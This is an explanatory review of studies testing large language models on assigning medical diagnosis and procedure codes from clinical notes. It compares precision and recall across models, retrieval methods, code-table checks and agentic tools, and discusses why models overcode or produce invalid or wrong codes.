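GPT-3.5 wrote 10 synthetic summaries from the codes of 10 real ones, and four clinicians rated all 20 from 1 to 5. Each average below covers 10 summaries, so it comes from 40 ratings. The clinicians were coauthors of the paper but had not helped develop the algorithms. Nobody told them which summaries were synthetic, but they said they could tell. The last two columns give Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

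| What the clinicians rated | Real, mean | Synthetic, mean | Real, kappa | Synthetic, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, rare codes | 4.35 | 4.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Correctness, other codes | 4.18 | 4.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Supporting information, rare codes | 4.68 | 3.00 | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| Supporting information, other codes | 4.55 | 2.78 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Whether such a patient could exist | 4.75 | 3.15 | 0.34 | −0.08 |
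| Whether the hospital course was plausible | 4.78 | 2.25 | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Acceptability for clinical use | 4.55 | 2.23 | −0.06 | 0.04 |

The synthetic summaries scored slightly higher than the real ones on correctness, but this partly reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to copy every condition from the prompt, often in the official wording. Doctors leave out what a colleague can infer from the medications. One synthetic summary described a patient with a loose left knee prosthesis and type 2 diabetes with vessel disease, and its final list had 39 entries. A clinician gave it full marks for correctness but the lowest mark for acceptability, commenting that it was vague and generic, with no context or narrative.

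Most of what GPT-3.5 invented was connections between the listed facts. One patient had an anxiety disorder, had fainted, and had broken a bone in the face. GPT-3.5 gave the anxiety disorder a large role in the fainting and the fracture that followed, which the clinicians thought unlikely. In another summary it wrote "Following a traumatic event" without saying what the event was. It also missed real connections, listing several complications of type 1 diabetes as if they were unrelated, and gave impacted ear wax the same prominence as serious conditions.

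Some of the invented details were required by the prompt, which included instructions to name a specific condition for any labeled "other" and to pick a number for any numeric range. The link between anxiety and fainting was not requested. Unsupported links like this matter in coding because some codes, such as E11.51, include a link between conditions.

The clinicians agreed poorly. No kappa reached 0.4, and 8 of the 14 were below zero, which is worse than chance. Falis and colleagues suggest that the clinicians, who work in Britain, were unused to the American style of the real summaries. Kappa can also understate agreement on a five-point scale, because it counts scores of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. The small differences in correctness are therefore weak evidence. The gap of more than two points in acceptability is harder to attribute to disagreement among the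 raters, but it comes from only 20 documents and one 2023 model.

### GPT-4 on clinical notes

MIMIC's terms of use forbid sharing its hospital data with third parties such as OpenAI. Falis and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure service with human review switched off. Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues (2023), in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models*, avoided the restriction by using 250 Spanish clinical case notes from a 2020 coding competition, which they had GPT-3.5 translate into English. Their scores are only loosely comparable with those above because the notes are not discharge summaries from an American hospital.

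In the simplest test, the researchers told each model that it was a clinical coder and asked it for the appropriate codes, without giving it any information about the code list.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained on MIMIC-IV | 22.5% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 16.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

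GPT-4 found about a quarter of the codes, and about five in six of the codes it proposed were wrong. PLM-ICD, another fixed-list program, did hardly better. It was trained on notes from one Boston hospital but tested on translated Spanish cases. LAAT's large lead over GPT-3.5 therefore depended partly on training and testing at the same hospital, and a hospital that bought such a program without retraining it might not get the same benefit.

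Boyle and colleagues tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as Falis and colleagues and got a similar F1, but the model proposed about one code per reference code in Boyle's test and about three and a half in Falis's. How much a model overcodes evidently depends on the notes and the prompt as well as on the model.

In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "C63.2 - Malignant neoplasm of left testis", but C63.2 is the code for cancer of the scrotum. A doctor checking only the descriptions would see the intended diagnosis and might approve it, while the insurer's computer would process only the code. Boyle and colleagues also scored the models on their descriptions instead of their codes, and GPT-4's F1 was about the same, at 18.8%. If mismatched codes had been its main problem, this score should have been clearly higher, although the matching required wording close to the official description and may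 have missed some correct answers.

### Choosing from 50 codes

Yang, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach*, gave GPT-4 summaries from MIMIC-III along with a list of the 50 most common ICD-9-CM codes and their descriptions, and asked which ones applied. Because the list was in the prompt, the model had almost no need to remember codes and little reason to invent them, so a wrong answer was mainly a wrong judgment about the patient. The test set had 1,729 summaries. The researchers tried giving GPT-4 the whole summary at once, and also cutting it into segments, coding each one separately and pooling the answers.

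| How GPT-4 received the summary | Precision | Recall | F1 | Codes proposed per reference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 50.0% | 47.1% | 48.4% | 0.9 |
| 10 segments | 48.2% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 1.5 |
| 25 segments | 38.9% | 74.4% | 51.1% | 1.9 |
| 50 segments | 22.5% | 74.9% | 34.6% | 3.3 |

Half of the codes that GPT-4 chose from the whole summary were wrong, and it missed more than half of the right ones. Cutting the text into ten pieces helped it find many more conditions with little loss of precision. Yang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models overlook information in the middle of long texts. Smaller pieces barely improved recall further and sharply reduced precision, probably because a few sentences on their own do not show whether a condition is current, suspected or already ruled out. GPT-4 predicted too many codes, with high recall and low precision,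 only when the text was segmented, although the paper's abstract describes GPT-4 this way without that qualification.

On the same task, an older program scored 56.1% when trained on 1,000 summaries, slightly below GPT-4's best result, and 72.5% when trained on about 8,000. The researchers' system, which used a second trained program to check GPT-4's proposals, reached 61.1% with 1,000 summaries. Three of the four researchers worked at Optum, part of the health insurer UnitedHealth Group. They had a reason to want their system to beat plain GPT-4, but they also published the segmented results that narrow its lead.

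Their examples of overcoding by the combined system show why such errors are hard to classify. The system assigned a code for a history of tobacco use based on the words "3 packs a day". This counted as an error because the hospital hadn't billed that code, but the code may well be true of the patient. Yang and colleagues point out that hospitals seldom report such codes because they bring in no money. In another case, the system cited a sentence about fever after an operation as evidence for a code for a previous coronary bypass. That sentence does not name the operation, so the detail came from somewhere else.

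Scores are much higher when each case has only one diagnosis to code. *AI integration in nephrology* tested ChatGPT on 100 simulated kidney cases and scored one diagnosis code for each. GPT-3.5 got 91 right in the first round and 87 in the second, while GPT-4 got 99 in both. The cases came from a single specialty and contained little irrelevant detail, so GPT-4's near-perfect score is little evidence of how well it would handle a discharge summary with 16 codes.

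### What kinds of codes the models add

Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting International Classification of Diseases Codes from Clinical Documentation*, studied why the errors occurred. They gave six models and a human coder 50 de-identified inpatient notes from the American Health Information Management Association, the coders' professional body.

The human coder found 165 distinct codes, and every model produced more, from 221 for Google's Gemini Advanced to 658 for Llama 2. Agreement with the coder was highest for GPT-4, at 15.2%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 at 12.7% and GPT-3.5 at 12.4%. Even for the primary diagnosis, the best model matched the coder only 26% of the time.

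The researchers then examined a random 10% subset to find what caused the discrepancies. For GPT-4, 60% were unsupported codes for possible diagnoses that no provider had confirmed. For GPT-3.5, 25% were vague codes. For Claude 2.1, an earlier Anthropic model, 35% were hallucinations and 22% were codes for symptoms that a recorded diagnosis already explained. The subset was small, so these percentages are rough.

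Later studies found the same errors. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) reports that both of its models often coded suspected conditions, which the rules discourage for outpatients, and symptoms whose cause the note already gave. The paper calls overcoding preferable to undercoding because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one. That holds for a short list that somebody checks, but with 50 wrong codes per summary, as in the GPT-3.5 test, deleting them could take longer than coding from scratch. Training reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a model built for the task that still had high recall and lower precision because it proposed too many codes.

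*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* describes a German test in which GPT-4o assigned codes from OPS, the German list of procedure codes, to surgeons' reports on the removal of meningiomas, which are tumors of the membranes around the brain. The model's most common error was to add a code for cranioplasty, the repair of a defect in the skull. A detailed account of the surgeon putting the patient's own piece of skull back in place appears to have triggered the error. The code is real, but it was wrong in these cases, and the German insurers' medical review service could have challenged the claim. Professional coders made almost no errors on the same reports. The surgeons did no better than GPT-4o at optimal coding, mostly because they miscoded the nerve monitoring used during the operation.

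These comparisons all depend on what counts as the right answer, which is often a single coder's list. In a study of 500 emergency department visits at Mount Sinai, physicians and two AI systems reviewed the codes without being told whether a clinician or a model had written them, according to the managed care journal AJMC (2025). This is fairer to codes that are accurate but were not billed. However, the models could look up similar past cases before choosing codes, so the study's main results do not show how a model performs alone.

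### A comparison with a specialized tool

Soroush and colleagues cite another test on clinical text as consistent with their own results. They report that a specialized program called Spark NLP captured 76% of the ICD-10-CM codes, while GPT-4 captured 58% and GPT-3.5 captured 40%. John Snow Labs, which makes and sells Spark NLP for Healthcare, ran the comparison and published it in a 2023 blog post, *Comparing Spark NLP for Healthcare and ChatGPT in Extracting ICD10-CM Codes*. Soroush and colleagues' reference list credits the post to Veysel Kocaman, the company's chief technology officer.

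The test was also very small, with five documents containing 50 medical problems to code. The three percentages do not measure the same thing. Spark NLP found all 50 problems and coded 38 correctly, or 76%. GPT-4 found 31 and coded 18 correctly, so its 58% is a share of those 31. GPT-3.5 found 38 and coded 13 correctly, which is 34%, although the company gives 40%.

| Program | Problems found | Correct codes | Correct, of those found | Correct, of all 50 |
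|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark NLP | 50 | 38 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 18 | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 13 | 34% | 26% |

Measured against all 50 problems, the vendor's lead is much larger than the figures in the Mount Sinai paper suggest, so the mixed denominators work against the company. The post gives both sets of figures, and John Snow Labs published its prompts and results. Even so, five documents chosen by a vendor are weak evidence for the size of the gap, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only five codes. Spark NLP could also search a stored database of codes for the closest match to each medical problem it marked in the text, while the GPT models had to produce each code from memory.

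## Tests that give the model the official code list

In the vendor's comparison, Spark NLP searched a database of codes, while the GPT models generated codes without looking them up. Any language model can use such a database. The official ICD-10-CM list is public, and software can check almost instantly whether a code is on it, so nonexistent codes should be the easiest coding error to remove. In tests since 2023, nonexistent codes almost disappeared when software limited the answers to real codes, but many of the answers were still wrong for the patient.

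A list helps even when a model has already identified the conditions to code. In an experiment from *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a language model could question a program that had the official descriptions of all the correct codes but did not reveal the codes themselves. Even with no limit on questions, the model's F1 was only 44% on one set of test cases, because it turned correct descriptions into close but wrong codes.

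### From a doctor's phrase to a code on the list

Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, divide the work into extraction, retrieval and selection. A check against the code table can follow. For a patient with a loose artificial knee, the whole process would run like this:

1. The model reads the note and lists the conditions to code, such as "loose left artificial knee".
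2. A search program compares that phrase with the official descriptions and returns the closest matches, typically 10 to 50 codes. Most programs compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The phrase can then match "mechanical loosening of internal left knee prosthetic joint" although the wording differs.
3. The model reads the candidates with their descriptions and picks T84.033A, or picks nothing if no candidate fits.
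4. Software looks up the chosen string in the code table and rejects it if it is missing or too general to bill.

The table check also works alone, on codes that a model wrote from memory. It can reject T84.034A but can't supply the correct code. If the software also displays the official description, users can see mismatches, such as when GPT-4 labeled the code for cancer of the scrotum as cancer of the left testis.

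In some vocabularies, software can detect invented codes without a code list. SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and Born and colleagues found that in most of the settings they tested, more than 99% of the nonexistent codes had an incorrect check digit. ICD-10-CM codes have no check digit, so software needs the code list to detect invented ones.

The search can also cover records of past visits instead of official descriptions. In Mount Sinai's emergency department study, the software drew on more than a million earlier visits and offered the model ten codes to choose from, according to Anjos de Almeida and colleagues. Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, says in Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* that this "small change made a big difference". Records of past visits have the advantage of containing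 doctors' own wording, but they can also pass on old coding mistakes.

### A perfect score on official descriptions

The highest score for retrieval comes from an easy test, first reported in *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools* (Kwan, 2024) and later published by Kwan, Chen and Cheung. A search program found the 15 ICD-10-CM codes closest to each of 100 descriptions, and GPT-3.5 chose among them. It got all 100 right, compared with 6 without the search results.

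However, the descriptions and the list that the program searched both used the official wording, so the search only had to match identical sentences. The stated scoring rule is also looser than an exact match, because a prediction counted if the main part of the code, before any subdivisions, was right. This may not have mattered much, since the 14 retrieval answers that Kwan prints all match in full. The result still shows that GPT-3.5's 6% was mostly a failure of memory, because the same model could tell similar codes apart when given their descriptions.

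Kwan's method did much worse on whole notes. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists results from an earlier comparison, in which the method reached an F1 of 27% on MDACE, a set of hospital notes that people had annotated with codes, and 35% on ACI-Bench, a set of notes from doctor's visits. A prompt that only asked a model to reason step by step scored 30% and 41%. A whole note doesn't supply a tidy phrase for each condition, so the hard part becomes extracting the conditions and deciding what belongs on the bill.

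### Searching down the code tree

Boyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 the list without a search program. ICD-10-CM is a tree, with chapters at the top, then blocks of related categories, then the categories and their subdivisions. The researchers showed the model the note and the chapter descriptions and asked which of the descriptions the note mentioned. For each chapter it picked, they showed it the blocks inside, and so on down to the billable codes. For example, to reach the code for the common cold, the model had to pick the chapter on respiratory diseases, then the block on upper respiratory infections. It never had to write a code from memory, and the software accepted only descriptions from the tree.

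The tests used the same 250 translated Spanish cases as the memory test.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 from memory | 16.1% | 24.2% | 19.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 with the tree | 8.7% | 33.1% | 13.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 from memory | 15.5% | 16.3% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| GPT-3.5 with the tree | 15.9% | 20.6% | 17.9% | 20.8% |

(The abstract gives GPT-4's F1 with the tree as 15.7%, which does not match the results table.)

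GPT-4 found more of the correct codes with the tree, especially rare ones, which is why its macro-averaged F1 rose. But it proposed almost four codes for every reference code, and more than nine in ten were wrong. A common failure was choosing several neighboring codes at once. In one case it assigned both B27.89 (mononucleosis with complications) and B27.80 (mononucleosis without complications). Both codes exist, so a table check would pass them, even though they can't both be true of one patient.

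The tree also makes early mistakes permanent, because the model never sees the codes inside a branch it has rejected. GPT-4 picked the right chapter for 83.5% of the reference codes, but the right block for only 50.1% and the right category for 40.1%.

### Where the correct code gets lost

Search programs also lose correct codes. In *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, Puts (2025) measured the loss at each step of a GPT-4 system on the same collection of Spanish cases, using an F1 score that required both the right code and the right supporting passage. The score was 50.9% after the system extracted the passages, 37.8% after the search, and 30.5% after GPT-4 chose from 50 candidates. An earlier system trained on the collection had reached 63.3%.

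Much of the loss came from differences between clinical and official wording. When Puts searched with phrases from the notes, the correct code was missing from the 50 results for 42.1% of the diagnoses in a sample. When GPT-4 rewrote each phrase as an official-sounding description before the search, the share fell to 37.1%. The system did even worse on procedures, partly because more than half of the procedure codes in the test data were incomplete and had no official description to search for.

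Chen and colleagues tracked the list of candidates as GPT-4o narrowed it down. Their system, KREL, searches the whole ICD-10-CM tree but keeps many branches open at once, which avoids some of the early mistakes in Boyle's method. A second program then ranks the results, and GPT-4o makes the final choice with the note and some coding rules in front of it. The averages on MDACE were:

| After this step | Codes per note | Recall | Precision |
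|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 73% | 1% |
| Ranking | 49 | 62% | 11% |
| Final choice by GPT-4o | 10 | 53% | 48% |

The search missed about a quarter of the correct codes and the ranking dropped more, so about 38% of them never reached GPT-4o. Only a separate check of rules for combined codes could restore any of these. The ranking removed the most wrong codes. GPT-4o's final choice raised precision the most, but about half of the codes it kept were still wrong. Only 30 of the 541 reference codes depended on an explicit rule linking codes, such as an instruction to code an underlying disease first. KREL found 20 of those 30, while a prompting method without the rules found 6.

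On 500 MIMIC-IV summaries, KREL achieved an F1 of 39%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o without the code list. All of the gain came from recall, which rose from 24% to 35%. Precision fell from 47% to 45%, even though every candidate code was real.

Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, found a smaller benefit. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, list the likely diagnoses for 958 MIMIC-IV stays, and a search program matched each diagnosis to ten official codes. Average recall rose from 18.0% to 20.6%, but recall of three-character categories did not improve. Recall was low partly because the data included no clinical notes. The method can't produce a nonexistent code, but it proposed about 143 codes per stay when the hospital had billed about 9, so a doctor would have to choose from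 the list before it could be used as a draft bill.

### GPT-5 with a lookup table and a reviewer

The fullest account of a more recent model comes from Optum, whose researchers had also run the 50-code test of GPT-4. In *LearnActCoder*, Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in two roles. A "Coder" reads the discharge summary, proposes a generous set of codes, and then goes through the categories again for codes it missed. Software looks up each proposed code and reports whether it exists and what it officially means. A "Judge" compares the codes with the note and either accepts them or asks for a revised set. The exchange can run for up to three rounds.

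The table contained 99.86% of the ICD-10 codes that GPT-5 proposed for MIMIC-IV patients and all of its CPT codes. Ghaffari and colleagues don't report a comparable rate for GPT-5 without the table, so it is unclear how many invented codes the check removed. GPT-5 may have written few in the first place. The table also held 192,214 ICD-10-CM entries, more than twice the number of codes in the current edition, so a code's presence in it doesn't prove that an insurer would accept it.

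The scores against the billed codes were far lower. The researchers ran three versions of the system on the same 250 MIMIC-IV summaries and averaged each measure over the notes.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone, one call | 44.8% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Coder and Judge | 36.1% | 48.0% | 39.8% |
| Coder and Judge with lessons from past errors | 40.3% | 44.8% | 40.8% |

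Adding the Judge did not improve F1, and none of the differences in F1 is statistically significant. The Judge was supposed to remove weakly supported codes, but the two-part system found more of the billed codes and proposed more wrong ones. For procedures, the three versions scored between 13% and 15%, even though the CPT codes all existed. The right procedure code often depends on billing details that are not in the summary, such as whether the bill comes from the doctor or the hospital.

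The lessons in the third version came from 25 other notes. GPT-5 coded those notes, compared its answers with the billed codes, and wrote a short lesson about each mismatch. The Coder then received the lessons about missed codes, and the Judge received the lessons about wrong codes. On MIMIC-IV, this raised precision by 4.2 points and lowered recall by 3.1. On 150 MIMIC-III notes, it raised F1 for CPT codes from 11.5% to 17.4%, but the 1.5-point gain for diagnoses could have been due to chance. Based on the MIMIC-IV results, a hospital could use such lessons to get fewer wrong diagnosis codes, but it would miss more correct ones. The lessons did not make GPT-5 clearly better at coding diagnoses. The process was also slow, taking about four minutes per note.

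GPT-5 sorted its own mistakes as it wrote the lessons. It had proposed 477 codes that the hospital hadn't billed, about 19 per note.

| Label | Wrong codes | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-coding | 227 | 48% | A condition with weak support, such as a passing mention |
| Wrong code type | 110 | 23% | A doctor's billing code where the hospital's applied |
| Specificity | 64 | 13% | The wrong level of detail, such as the side or how acute the illness was |
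| Other or invalid | 63 | 13% | Codes that fit none of the other labels |
| Documentation gap | 13 | 3% | A mismatch that GPT-5 blamed on the records |

Nonexistent codes made up at most 13% of the total, which is the share in the "other or invalid" row. The largest group consists of real codes for conditions that the note did not adequately establish, and a code table can't detect those. The specificity label covers both codes that were too vague and codes that were too detailed, so it doesn't show how often codes included invented detail.

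These shares are rough. They come from 25 MIMIC-III notes, and no professional coder checked the labels. The notes use ICD-9-CM and CPT codes, but the system had no lookup table for ICD-9-CM. A model explaining its own errors may also attribute too many of them to the documentation, which matters for the study's most far-reaching result.

### When the billed codes are wrong or out of reach

GPT-5 labeled 256 of its 1,028 mismatches, or 24.9%, as documentation gaps. Of these, 243 were codes that the hospital had billed and GPT-5 had missed. The label usually meant that the discharge summary alone did not appear to support the billed code. The coder may have found the condition elsewhere in the record, or billed it without good support. Ghaffari and colleagues treat these cases as an apparent limit of working from one document, not as proof that the hospital was wrong.

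If the labels are roughly right, even a perfect reader could not reach full recall in a MIMIC test that uses only the summary. The 243 codes are 44% of the codes GPT-5 missed in those notes. On the 150 MIMIC-III notes, its recall for diagnoses before it had any lessons was also 44%. Out of 100 billed codes, it would therefore match 44 and miss 56, and about 25 of the missed codes would have no support in the summary. The highest possible recall would then be about 75%, and GPT-5 would have found 44 of those 75 codes, or 59%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the labels cover procedures as well as diagnoses and come from different notes than the recall figure.

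Precision has a similar problem. Sarvari and colleagues declined to report it because hospitals often leave valid diagnoses off the bill and several codes may be acceptable for one condition. Some of the GPT-5 codes counted as wrong were probably true of the patient. But omitting precision hides overcoding completely, so it seems better to report precision as a pessimistic estimate.

The ceiling also affects some programs more than others. A program trained on a hospital's past bills can learn which codes that hospital tends to add for a certain kind of patient. It may then correctly guess a billed code that the summary doesn't support, which would raise its score.

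Trained people also disagree about codes. Sarvari and colleagues cite an average coding accuracy of about 80%. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases and only about half of the codes they entered were appropriate. An F1 of 41% against billed codes therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's work is wrong, but it isn't evidence of good coding either. Only an expert who reviews the full record can determine how much of the gap comes from the model's errors.

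### Coding rules help more than the catalog

In a German study, *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) used a better answer key and examined what kind of reference material a model needs. They gave GPT-5 the surgeons' reports on 100 meningioma operations and asked for the OPS procedure codes. To define the correct codes, they reviewed every report and settled doubtful cases with the hospital's professional coders. They counted GPT-5's coding of a report as correct only if it got the operation, the surgical approach and all the required extra codes right.

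They ran the test in August and September 2025 with five sets of material.

| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly | Total mistakes | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
| The official OPS catalog | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Phrases from 50 other reports, with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| Rules for when each common code applies | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 14 | 6 |

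Lehmann and colleagues count nonexistent codes as hallucinations, along with real codes matched to the wrong part of the operation. Across the five versions, there were about 19 nonexistent codes and 16 mismatched ones per 100 reports.

Giving GPT-5 the catalog halved its hallucinations. Mistakes about the main procedure or approach, which could lead an insurer to reject the claim, fell from 26% to 8%, but the number of fully correct reports did not increase. The catalog is a 662-page list that defines each code but gives little help in deciding when to use it. GPT-5 received it as an uploaded file, so it did not have to choose codes from the list, as a table check would have required. The written rules were far shorter and nearly doubled the number of correct reports.

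The paper's error table lists 66 incorrectly coded reports for each of the first two versions, which can't be right if 44 of 100 were correct. The other three rows add up. The result also may not extend far, because all the reports described one kind of operation at one hospital, and the rules covered the codes most common in those operations. The surgeons had coded 69% of reports correctly in the group's earlier study, under somewhat looser criteria. GPT-5 appears to have matched or beaten them when given detailed rules for a narrow task, but writing such rules for every kind of hospital stay would be a much larger job.

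### When no code fits

A model choosing from a list also has to return no code when nothing on the list fits. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues tested 33 models on this using the International Classification of Primary Care, a system of about 1,300 categories for general practice. They used 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a code search engine. For each expression, the models received 10 to 200 search results and had to return one code, or an empty answer if no result was good enough.

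Nonexistent codes fell to almost zero in most models. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 43% without the search results to at least 70% with them, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reached 87%. Most of this came from the search engine, since taking its first result every time, without any language model, scored 80%.

The models seldom gave an empty answer, and some assigned a code even to unintelligible text. The researchers broke down the wrong answers:

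- In 49%, a correct code was among the results and the model picked another.
- In 35%, the expression was too unspecific for any code, but the model chose one anyway.
- In 16%, a correct code existed but the search had not found it, and the model settled for a different one.

So in about half of the errors, the model should have chosen none of the results it was shown. This is a serious weakness for billing. When a model that must choose from real codes doesn't know the answer, it will produce a plausible code, which is harder to notice than the impossible code a model may write from memory, because software can catch impossible codes.

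The answer key was partly at fault. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the search results included codes for recreational use and for substance abuse, but the key accepted only one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, considered both in its written reasoning, which revealed the mistake. The models also received the expressions without a patient note, so they had no context to resolve such ambiguities. The newest models in the test dated from the first half of 2025, and later ones may be better at leaving an answer blank.

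### What "zero hallucination" guarantees

Some developers present it as a safety guarantee that their systems output no nonexistent codes. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025), which has "Zero-Hallucination" in its subtitle, describes a system in which a small language model proposes codes and software then tests them. The software checks that each code exists, that the note contains evidence for it, that the note doesn't deny the condition, that the condition is current, and that the code doesn't conflict with another.

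The first check rejects every string that is not in the official list, which proves that every code the system assigns is in the list. Yu calls a nonexistent code a Type I hallucination and a real code for a condition the patient doesn't have a Type II hallucination, and claims to eliminate only Type I. The proof is sound, but it would also hold for a program that assigned every patient I10, the code for high blood pressure. The checks for evidence, denial and timing use approximate methods, and Yu says they carry no such guarantee. In the paper's main results, 12% of the codes the system assigned were wrong.

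The system's knowledge base, which links medical terms to codes, also covers only 1,500 codes, about 2% of ICD-10-CM. Yu chose them largely because they occur often, so the rare codes, where models most need help, are the most likely to be missing. Yu leaves covering the full list to future work.

Several of the reported numbers can't be right. The abstract gives a precision of 92%, while the results table gives 88%. One row for GPT-4 lists 90% of its codes as correct and 18% as nonexistent, which adds up to 108%. When Yu switched off the check for denied conditions, 8% of the assigned codes were reported as nonexistent, although the existence check was still running and should have rejected them all. The proof doesn't depend on these figures, but they are the basis for the claim that the system matches GPT-4 at coding.

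### Results for newer models

Models can now call a search tool repeatedly while they work, instead of receiving one set of results. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) compares models with and without such tools. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in 2026, and found that tools raised its precision on rare codes from 12.7% to 31.7% and its recall from 32.2% to 39.9%. F1 rose from 18.2% to 35.4%. In one case, the model made 14 tool calls in 80 seconds and found both correct codes. Even with tools, about two in three of the rare codes it proposed were wrong according to the study's answer key.

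No comparable breakdown appears to exist for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models. The closest evidence is Claude Opus 5's score of 63.57% on the MedCode leaderboard. Vals AI built that test from 2,755 de-identified patient records that cover whole hospital stays and include primary and secondary diagnosis codes. Using the whole stay should reduce the problem of codes that a single summary doesn't support. But the overall score doesn't separate Claude Opus 5's omissions from real codes it gave for conditions the patient did not have.

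## Why models write plausible but wrong codes, and what training changes

Models write nonexistent codes when working from memory, and many of the real codes they write are wrong. Searching a code list keeps the nonexistent codes out of their answers. Researchers have proposed several causes for both kinds of error, mostly after looking for patterns in the errors, but few have run an experiment that changes only one suspected cause.

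### Rare codes

The best-supported cause of these errors is the rarity of the code. In the Mount Sinai test, models recalled common codes far more often than rare ones, but Soroush and colleagues could only guess that the models' training text was the reason. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so they counted how often their own hospitals used each code instead. They also write that frequency had the largest effect on performance, but their results support this only for ICD-9-CM and CPT. For ICD-10-CM, code length correlated most strongly with accuracy. Long codes are usually specific and so probably rarer, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

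Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond ICD Codes*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, to write the diagnosis codes for MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They could therefore count how many times each code appeared in the training summaries.

| Times the code appears in the training data | Number of codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.8% |
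| 101 to 500 | 887 | 37.7% |
| 51 to 100 | 760 | 25.3% |
| 11 to 50 | 2,711 | 16.0% |
| 1 to 10 | 11,279 | 3.5% |

About 70% of the codes are in the last row, where the model almost always failed.

It is less clear whether rarity makes models write nonexistent codes. GPT-4 did so more often on Mount Sinai's full list than on the sample weighted toward common codes. But Born and colleagues found almost no link between rarity and nonexistent codes for SNOMED CT, the vocabulary for patient records. They also found no significant link with the rarity of the doctor's wording, so models were about as likely to invent a code for a common phrase as for a misspelling or a one-off abbreviation. The results may differ because SNOMED CT numbers mostly stay inside patient records, so a concept that is common in hospitals can have a number that is rare in public text.

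### How models split codes

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the neighboring pair that occurs most often. *Representation Learning of Structured Data for Medical Foundation Models* (Dwivedi, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the string "aaabdaaabac", where three merges turn each "aaab" into a single token. The merges depend on how often characters occur together, so they need not follow the structure of a medical code.

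One possible split of T84.033A, the code for a loose left knee prosthesis, is:

T | 84 | . | 033 | A

The token "033" covers three facts: a mechanical complication (0), loosening (3) and the left knee (3). The code for the right knee would contain "032". A person can see that only the last digit has changed, but the two tokens are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model has to learn from examples how they are related. Each model has its own vocabulary, so the split varies. Dwivedi and colleagues use a made-up code, AC310, which could become AC and 310, or AC, 3 and 10. They argue that such splits are harmful because a code has meaning as a whole.

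Soroush and colleagues write that their study "reaffirms the limitations of LLM tokenization", and compare the problem to the trouble language models have with spelling and arithmetic. However, they did not test different ways of splitting the codes into tokens. Tokenization could explain the lower accuracy on long codes, since a longer code usually has more tokens to get right, but so could the rarity of those codes.

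Dwivedi and colleagues trained a model on patients' past codes and notes to predict new codes. Merging codes that often occur together into one token raised the share of correct codes found in the top five predictions from 70.9% to 72.5%. Both versions kept each code whole, so the experiment did not measure the harm from splitting a code.

### Replacing the code with another identifier

Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing tokenization by training models to write something other than the ICD code. They point out that the ICD tree can separate closely related conditions. For example, coders must report pleural mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung's lining, together with the malignant fluid it causes around the lung, but the two codes are in different chapters.

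To group codes by meaning, the researchers wrote a profile of each one, with its official description, its place in the ICD tree and some synonyms. They converted each profile into an embedding and had software sort the codes into up to 128 groups, then sort each group twice more in the same way. The group numbers form the code's "semantic identifier", with an extra token if two codes end up with the same numbers. Three codes for heart failure show the result:

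| Code | Meaning | Semantic identifier |
|---|---|---|
| I50.21 | Acute systolic heart failure | 40, 109, 0 |
| I50.31 | Acute diastolic heart failure | 40, 109, 1 |
| I50.22 | Chronic systolic heart failure | 40, 110, 0 |

In ICD-10-CM, I50.21 and I50.22 are neighbors. Here the two acute conditions are closest, and their identifiers share the first two tokens. The model learns to write these identifiers for each discharge summary, and software converts them back into ICD codes. During training, the model also practices turning profiles into identifiers and back.

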